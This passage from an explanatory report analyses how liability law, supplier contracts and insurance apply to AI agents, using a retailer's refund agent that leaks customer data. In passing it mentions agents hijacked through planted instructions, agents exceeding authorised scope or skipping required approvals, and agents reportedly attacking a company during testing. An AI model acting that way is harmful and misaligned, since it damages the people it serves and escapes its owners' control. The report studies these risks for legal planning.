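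Under the directive, the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer, even if the developer is a company building an agent for its own use. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The directive doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, but a supplier that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the software's defects.

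The directive covers only some losses, and only those of human beings:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss, such as a refund paid to the wrong card |
| Damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work | Damage to property used only for work |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Destruction of data used for work, leaks of data, and breaches of privacy |
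| | Discrimination |

The directive therefore doesn't cover the refund agent's typical mistakes or its most serious one. PocketOS couldn't have used the directive to claim for its deleted database either. A family could claim if a household agent erased the only copy of their photographs, but probably not if they could restore them from a backup for free.

ActuIA reports that in October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The directive wouldn't help these customers because it excludes financial losses, but laws on unauthorised payments might.

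### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" is not enough to make an unsafe product safe.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't do so if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control of a product while it can still send updates, as it can for nearly every agent that runs in the cloud. The directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to issue updates, but one that stops may be liable for the resulting harm.

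Issuing an update doesn't in itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Courts can take a recall into account, but it doesn't create a presumption of a defect. This helps a supplier that withdraws a model as a precaution.

An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If somebody hijacks a defective household agent through a planted instruction and wipes a family's files, the manufacturer can't pay the family less because the attacker was partly to blame. It can pay less if the family's own carelessness, such as failing to install a security update, contributed to the loss.

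### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. But once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of logs may not be enough.

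The court must presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The link between defect and damage | The claimant has established the defect, and the damage is typical of it |
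| A defect, the link, or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely |

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even prove that explaining it would be difficult. A product without the logging required by law can also trigger the presumption about safety rules.

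Manufacturers can still avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. It is not enough that their own engineers didn't know about the defect. A developer whose model had failed in the same way in a published test would struggle to use this defence.

### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

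A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

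If the retailer buys an agent to answer questions about kettles and rewrites its instructions to make it more polite, the change would not meet either condition. If the retailer then connects the agent to customers' smart kettles so that it can switch them on, it has given the agent a new purpose and created a fire hazard. Unless the supplier had foreseen this use, the retailer would probably be liable as the manufacturer if the agent boiled an empty kettle and burned down a kitchen. The retailer could avoid liability by proving that the fire came from a part of the product that its change didn't affect.

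A substantial modification can also bring an older agent under the new rules, because the directive treats the modified version as a new product. The 1985 rules may therefore not apply permanently to an agent that a company launched in November 2026.

### Late national laws

Until the directive becomes national law, a customer cannot rely on it against a company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Many countries will miss the deadline of 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

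The German parliament has since passed its law, voting for it in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

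Even the national laws that are ready differ on some points. The directive lets countries exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and Finland does so. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a less demanding test for when proof is too difficult, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it. A supplier that sells the same agent in both Germany and Finland should plan for the stricter country's rules.

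### Contracts with suppliers

A contract between the retailer and its supplier divides losses only between those two. It can't take away a customer's rights, and the Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. But for losses outside the directive, such as the leaked address, the contract largely determines how much the retailer can recover from the supplier.

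Suppliers usually write the first draft, and it tends to favour them:

| Clause | A common starting position | What the retailer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability cap** | The fees the customer paid in the last 12 months | A separate, higher cap for data disclosures and wrong payments |
| **Excluded losses** | No compensation for "indirect" losses or lost profits | A list of costs the supplier will cover, such as investigating a leak and notifying customers |
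| **The agent's actions** | The customer is responsible for whatever the agent does with its access | An exception for actions the retailer's settings prohibited, or that followed an unannounced change |
| **Indemnity** | The supplier pays if a third party sues over copyright | The same for claims over leaked data and security failures |
| **Audit rights** | A certificate or a summary report | Tool-call logs, exact model versions, and test results after an incident |
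| **Updates** | The supplier may change the model at any time | Notice, time to test, and the option to stay on the old version for a while |

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, but it is often limited to claims by third parties. An indemnity with that limit would cover compensation to the customer but not the retailer's own costs of searching the log.

The clause on the agent's actions deserves the closest reading, because it can make the retailer responsible for a fault it couldn't see or fix. AB 316 probably doesn't cancel such a clause, because the supplier would be relying on the retailer's agreement and wouldn't have to argue that the AI acted autonomously.

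Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts assign responsibility for safety updates and give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim. They should also check who can recover compensation from whom. The Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer that has compensated a victim recover the money from others who are liable, but a small software company can have its business customer waive that right in advance. A company that sells an agent under its own brand could therefore waive its only means of recovering the money.

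A small retailer has little chance of changing a large developer's standard terms. A start-up may offer a generous promise to cover losses, but that promise may be worthless if one big claim would bankrupt the company. In both cases, the retailer should expect to bear the loss itself, so it should limit what the agent can access.

### One disclosure and four parties

Suppose the retailer bought its refund agent from a supplier, which rents the model from a developer. The retailer pays the supplier $2,000 a month, and the supplier pays the developer $500 a month to use the model on this account. Each contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, so the supplier owes the retailer at most $24,000, and the developer owes the supplier at most $6,000. The example and its figures are invented. After a model update, the agent emails one customer's address to another customer, which costs the retailer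 $100,000, including compensation.

**The customer** claims against the retailer under the GDPR. The retailer decided why and how to use her data, so it has to pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. It can't, because it gave the agent access to every customer's orders. She could also sue the supplier, but only if it broke one of the GDPR's duties for companies that process data on another's behalf, or ignored the retailer's instructions. She has no contract with the developer and would struggle to prove it was negligent.

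The retailer claims against the supplier for breach of contract. It has to show that the update probably caused the disclosure, and the timing alone doesn't prove this. If it kept the old version of the model, it can run the same request a few hundred times on both versions and compare the results.

The supplier will reply that the retailer should have restricted the agent's access. If the supplier loses, it can claim against the developer, which will probably say it never promised an error-free model.

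| Outcome | Retailer bears | Supplier bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer can't prove that the update was at fault | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both claims succeed, with the standard caps | $76,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Both claims succeed, but the supplier had agreed to a $250,000 cap for data disclosures | $0 | $94,000 | $6,000 |

With the standard caps, the retailer bears at least three-quarters of the loss even if it wins on every point. It would recover the same $24,000 if a court held it half responsible, because half the loss is more than the cap. The higher cap protects the retailer but leaves most of the loss with the supplier, which has no matching promise from the developer, so a careful supplier will resist the higher cap or charge more.

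### Who should bear more of the loss

Many politicians want developers to pay more for the harm AI causes. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on national law.

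In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also called the Act sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

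The AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive and the GDPR fill only part of this gap. For example, Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the Product Liability Directive when OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test, because it is a company. Van Sparrentak wants a law that would also cover harm done during testing and development.

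There are good reasons to make developers pay more even when a deployer is involved. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can spot a fault that each of thousands of customers would see only once. A developer that pays almost nothing when its update causes a leak also has less reason to test the update. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that making providers share information with deployers is enough to settle who is responsible.

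The argument for holding deployers liable is that they control how the agent is used. The retailer chose the task, connected the tools and kept the savings. The developer doesn't know that its model can read other customers' orders, and it can't stop the retailer from allowing this. If developers had to pay for the harm caused by every such decision, careful deployers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. Developers might also forbid useful but risky work, or refuse to serve small companies that they couldn't check.

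The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the leaked address, that is probably the retailer, which could have had ordinary software check each email for another customer's details before it was sent. The answer changes if the supplier replaced the model without notice and a setting that had worked before had no effect on the new one, because the retailer wouldn't have known to test it.

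Customers shouldn't have to work out whether the company that deployed the agent or its supplier was at fault. It is reasonable for them to claim in full from the company they dealt with, and for that company to recover from its supplier when only the supplier could have prevented the fault. Capping the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees blocks most of that recovery. Low caps are defensible for faults the deployer can control, but much harder to justify for a change the supplier made without telling anyone.

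## How liability and insurance change the decision to launch or roll back

A company that can leave part of a loss with somebody else has less reason to stop a risky agent. Before counting serious errors, the refund agent earns the retailer $2.50 per request. The retailer therefore breaks even when

rate of serious errors × the retailer's cost per serious error = $2.50.

If the retailer bears the full $100,000 loss, it breaks even when such losses occur at a rate of one in 40,000. If contracts or weak enforcement leave it with only 20% of the loss, or $20,000, it can profitably keep running the agent up to a rate of one in 8,000. If the retailer knew about a fault and ignored it, higher fines and damages might raise its cost to $300,000, and it should stop at one in 120,000.

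The retailer can also restrict the agent to logged-in customers, which ends the disclosures but reduces its savings by $18,000 a month.

| Retailer's cost per serious error | Suspending beats continuing above | Restricting beats continuing above |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 111,000 |
| $300,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

After the disclosure that followed the model update, the agent's owner had two estimates of how often it would leak data, one in 70,000 and one in 14,000. If each disclosure cost $100,000, restricting the agent was the better choice under both estimates. If each cost $20,000, she would leave the agent alone under the one-in-70,000 estimate. At a rate of just under one in 8,000 and $100,000 per disclosure, the agent would leak data two or three times a month, causing about $250,000 of harm while earning the retailer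 $50,000.

The incentive to fix or stop the agent depends on who bears the other 80% of the loss. A supplier that has to pay will want to fix the model. If the loss stays with customers because few people sue over a leaked address, nobody who can stop the agent has a financial reason to do so.

A liability cap can make the second disclosure more expensive for the retailer than the first. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit the company's total liability under the agreement to 12 months' fees. If the retailer's $24,000 cap also applies to total liability, one disclosure can use it up, and the retailer will pay for the next one alone.

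### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

The law of negligence is supposed to make companies count the harm they do to others. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

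B < P × L.

Assume that a disclosure does $100,000 in total harm, whoever bears it. With 20,000 requests a month and one disclosure per 200,000 requests, the expected harm is $10,000 a month. If an automatic check of outgoing emails costs $1,000 a month and prevents 90% of disclosures, it avoids $9,000 of harm a month, and leaving it out is negligent. Having people approve every request costs $60,000 a month and could prevent at most $20,000 of harm from both kinds of error, so the formula doesn't require it.

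Limiting the agent to logged-in customers costs $18,000 a month. Before the first disclosure, that was more than the $10,000 of harm it would have prevented. Afterwards, the owner had two estimates of the expected harm, about $29,000 and $140,000 a month, both more than the restriction would cost. A set-up can therefore go from reasonable to negligent from one week to the next without anyone changing it.

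Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, and rarely do this calculation. They consider common practice and official guidance as well as cost, so a retailer that ignored IMDA's voluntary framework might have to explain why to a court.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The retailer would buy the $1,000 email check under either rule, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. As the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980, the rules differ on who pays for the harm that remains. Suppose an agent with every reasonable safeguard earns its owner $50,000 a month but still does $70,000 of harm to other people. Under strict liability, the owner would lose $20,000 a month and so would retire the agent. Under negligence, the owner could keep running it unless a court decided that using an agent for the job was itself careless, which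 courts seldom do.

Strict liability therefore gives a company more reason to retire an agent that no safeguard can make safe enough. But the EU's strict product liability rules don't cover the refund agent's main harms, which are wrong payments and leaked addresses.

### What changes after the first incident

After the first disclosure, the retailer has a dated record of the fault and can no longer say that its error rate was an honest guess. The next customer's lawyer will ask what it has done since then. In the United States, a company that consciously disregarded a known danger may owe punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. An EU data protection authority setting a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what the company did to limit the damage, and any relevant earlier infringements.

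The first incident can also create a duty to warn. Many US states require a manufacturer to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Courts consider how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people exposed to it. A supplier of a hosted agent can email every deployer, so it would struggle to justify not warning them about a dangerous fault. It is less clear whether this rule covers software that only leaks data. The retailer should still report the fault to its supplier in writing, so that the supplier can't later claim it didn't know.

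In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, said that directors must try in good faith to have a system that alerts them to serious problems. Under later cases, directors can be personally liable if they had no such system or consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf.

The closest parallel to a rollback decision is Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX after the plane's first crash in October 2018. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring aircraft safety and treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed the claim to proceed, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

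Most of these claims fail, because shareholders have to show bad faith and not just poor oversight. In 2022 the same court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. A retailer's directors are very unlikely to be liable for one leaked address, or for a wrong decision if they read the incident report and restricted the agent. Directors face more risk if their company's agents prescribe medicine or control aircraft and the board never asks about them. In 2023 the court extended the duty to senior executives within their own areas, which could include the executive who approved the launch.

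### Whether a rollback counts as an admission

US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely removes one reason a manager may hesitate to restrict an agent, which is that the change could look like an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use the measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit.

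Suppose the retailer gives its agent narrower access after the first disclosure. The first customer can't present that change to a federal jury as proof of carelessness. She can use it for some other purposes:

| If the retailer argues that | She may use the restriction to show that |
|---|---|
| Narrower access was technically impossible | It was feasible |
| Only the supplier could change the agent's access | The retailer controlled it |
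| The original set-up was the safest available | The witness who said so isn't credible |

The rule has other gaps. It covers only measures taken after the injury in question. If the retailer restricts the agent, restores full access a month later and then leaks a second customer's address, the second customer can cite the earlier restriction as evidence. Many courts also admit a company's internal investigation even when they exclude the repair that followed it. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's doesn't apply to strict product liability.

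England and Wales have no equivalent rule, so a judge can hear about a later repair if it is relevant. Judges there decide nearly all civil claims without a jury, and they know that a later improvement may prove little about earlier care. In 1869 Baron Bramwell rejected the argument that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence.

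Fear that a rollback will be treated as an admission is therefore a poor reason to leave a faulty agent running. Delay might keep one piece of evidence out of the first customer's case, but it would give the second customer proof that the retailer knew about the fault and did nothing.

### Logs that help and logs that hurt

The audit trail can prove that the retailer was careful or careless. Suppose the number of blocked attempts to open another customer's order rises from 20 a week to 60, and two weeks later a customer's address leaks. The retailer's best defence is a log showing that the owner investigated within two days and tightened the agent's access. If the log shows that nobody looked at the alarm, it may be the customer's best evidence.

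Recording less can increase a company's legal risk. In a US negligence case, the customer has to prove carelessness. Missing records make that harder, but the customer can argue that running an agent without a log was itself careless. In the EU, the GDPR's burden of proof and the product rules' presumption of a defect also work against a company that can't produce its records.

In the US, a company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, or can decide the case against it. The retailer should delete old logs on a fixed schedule, but stop deleting relevant ones as soon as a claim looks likely.

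Involving lawyers keeps only some documents from being disclosed in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had its outside lawyers direct a security firm's investigation. A federal court still ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report in 2020, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. The retailer should expect a court to read its incident review. Staff should write down what they know and when they learned it, and leave guesses about legal fault to the lawyers.

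These rules favour a company that keeps good logs and acts on them. In a US court, at least, a company that collects warnings and ignores them may be worse off than one that never had an alarm, so the retailer shouldn't switch on an alarm until someone has time to respond to it.

### What ordinary insurance leaves out

In January 2026, insurers in the United States gained standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, describes the forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. It defines generative AI to include any model that is trained on data and can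 create content or responses, which would include the refund agent's model.

That exclusion would hardly affect the refund agent, because general liability policies don't normally pay for wrong refunds, and many already exclude data leaks. It matters much more for an agent that can switch on customers' kettles, because the insurer could refuse the claim if a kettle started a kitchen fire.

Nobody knows how many policies contain the exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, of 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't put it in anyone's policy, so the headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) is overstated. AIG, for example, has filed an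 exclusion but, according to CSIS, has no current plans to use it.

Regulators have seldom stood in the way. CSIS cites a report that state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

Other policies have different gaps:

| Policy | What it normally covers | The gap for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Data leaks, hacking and the resulting costs | Losses with no security failure, such as refunds the agent was authorised to pay but got wrong |
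| **Crime** | Theft and fraud | A mistake with no thief |
| **Errors and omissions** | Clients' losses from faulty professional work | Some insurers exclude any use of AI |
| **Directors and officers** | Claims that directors failed in their duties | Some insurers exclude any use of AI |

The last two gaps come from a form that the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the form excludes the use and development of AI, the policyholder's AI policies, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. A board whose policy has this exclusion could be uninsured against a claim that it ignored warnings about an agent. No leading court case has yet settled how to read such wording.

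Cyber insurance is the most likely to pay for the leaked address. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). The difficult cases are losses an agent causes using access its owner deliberately gave it. Some insurers are also considering lower limits. Life Insurance International describes draft terms from Beazley and QBE that would cap payments for certain AI losses at about 10% of the policy's value. On a $1 million policy, the cap would be about $100,000, enough to pay for one of the retailer's disclosures. Beazley said the drafts were not in any active policy, and QBE denied that it was pulling back from insuring AI risks.

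CSIS reports that in July 2026 the organisation behind the January forms confirmed it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI. Some insurers' filings already include autonomous agents in their definition of generative AI, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

### Cover for agents and the controls insurers ask for

Specialist policies now fill some of these gaps. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that the policy covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or exposes data. One of Cowbell's examples is an agent that misreads approval records and pays some suppliers twice. The policy may also cover the cost of isolating the agent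 and preserving evidence.

Cowbell's policy matches the refund agent's risks much more closely than the one from HSB, part of the Munich Re group. HSB's policy fills the gap left by the January forms, so it covers injury, property damage and advertising claims. Cowbell sells its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved its wording or price and that state guarantee funds won't pay if the insurer fails.

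Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else pays, as with the retailer that bears only 20% of its losses. Suppose a policy pays everything above the first $20,000 of each disclosure. At one disclosure in 200,000 requests, the insurer expects to pay $8,000 a month. If the retailer let the rate rise to one in 8,000, the insurer would expect to pay $200,000 a month, and a $1 million annual limit would run out after about five months. To limit moral hazard, an insurer has to know how its customer runs the agent.

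Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls govern them. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *When AI goes off-script*, suggests that insurers ask about access limits, written prohibitions for autonomous systems and staff use of unauthorised AI. Munich Re's aiSure agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds that rate, which works only if someone measures the errors. The retailer could answer most of these questions from its launch file.

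Some insurers ask for less. Testudo, which covers companies that use other firms' AI, promised before its launch to offer a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". A busy retailer may prefer that, but an insurer that skips these audits is unlikely to notice that the retailer's agent can open every customer's order.

There is little evidence that insurers' demands make agents safer. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says that its agents went through 5,835 tests to earn the AIUC-1 certificate and that this made insurance available for them. Its account doesn't show whether the agents now make fewer mistakes.

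Cyber insurance has a longer record, and it isn't encouraging. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while setting shallow security requirements and enforcing them unevenly. CSIS's own position is unclear. It first writes that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, then accepts that insurers "priced risk without disciplining it".

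Before buying a policy, the retailer should ask whether it pays for a precautionary suspension. If the policy covers a second disclosure but not the savings lost by suspending the agent after the first, the retailer has another reason to keep the agent running.

### Whether liability slows adoption or fails to prompt rollback

CSIS predicts that insurance exclusions will slow the use of AI because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do, but its report doesn't measure any slowdown. The report also cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey doesn't show whether any company cancelled a project because it lacked cover.

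The most direct evidence on whether liability deters companies from adopting AI is a 2020 survey of European companies, which the European Commission cited when it proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022. Among companies that planned to use AI but weren't yet doing so, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The survey predates today's agents, and the obstacles companies named may not be what stopped their projects. McKinsey found that agent use has grown among large organisations, which doesn't suggest that fear of lawsuits has held many back. Adoption might have been faster with clearer rules, but nobody seems to have measured that.

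Research on other products suggests that the effect of liability depends on how much it costs. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that US manufacturers with moderate product liability costs tended to do more research and development, while those with very high costs did less. Liability costs could plausibly be high enough to deter a company from launching a useful medical advice agent, but probably not a refund agent.

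There is also no direct evidence for the opposite complaint, that liability is too weak to prompt early rollback. Sinch's survey found that exposed customer data was the most common main reason for withdrawing an agent, but the reasons the survey listed didn't include legal claims. The argument rests on incentives. For agents like the retailer's, it is the stronger of the two complaints, because suppliers cap what they owe and few customers will sue over a sum like the C$812 Air Canada had to pay.

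Insurance premiums don't yet do much to correct this. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from ordinary policies that don't mention agents. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of that company's report, describes the risk as largely unpriced. A retailer with such a policy pays the same premium whether its agent leaks data once a year or once a week, at least until the retailer makes a claim.

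As exclusions replace this unpriced cover, companies will bear more of their own losses, which could delay some launches and make some rollbacks earlier. For the refund agent, the break-even rate would move from one in 8,000 back towards one in 40,000. The retailer should set its rollback thresholds using the full $100,000 now, before its insurer forces the change and regardless of who is due to pay, because a cap can run out and an insurer can refuse a claim.
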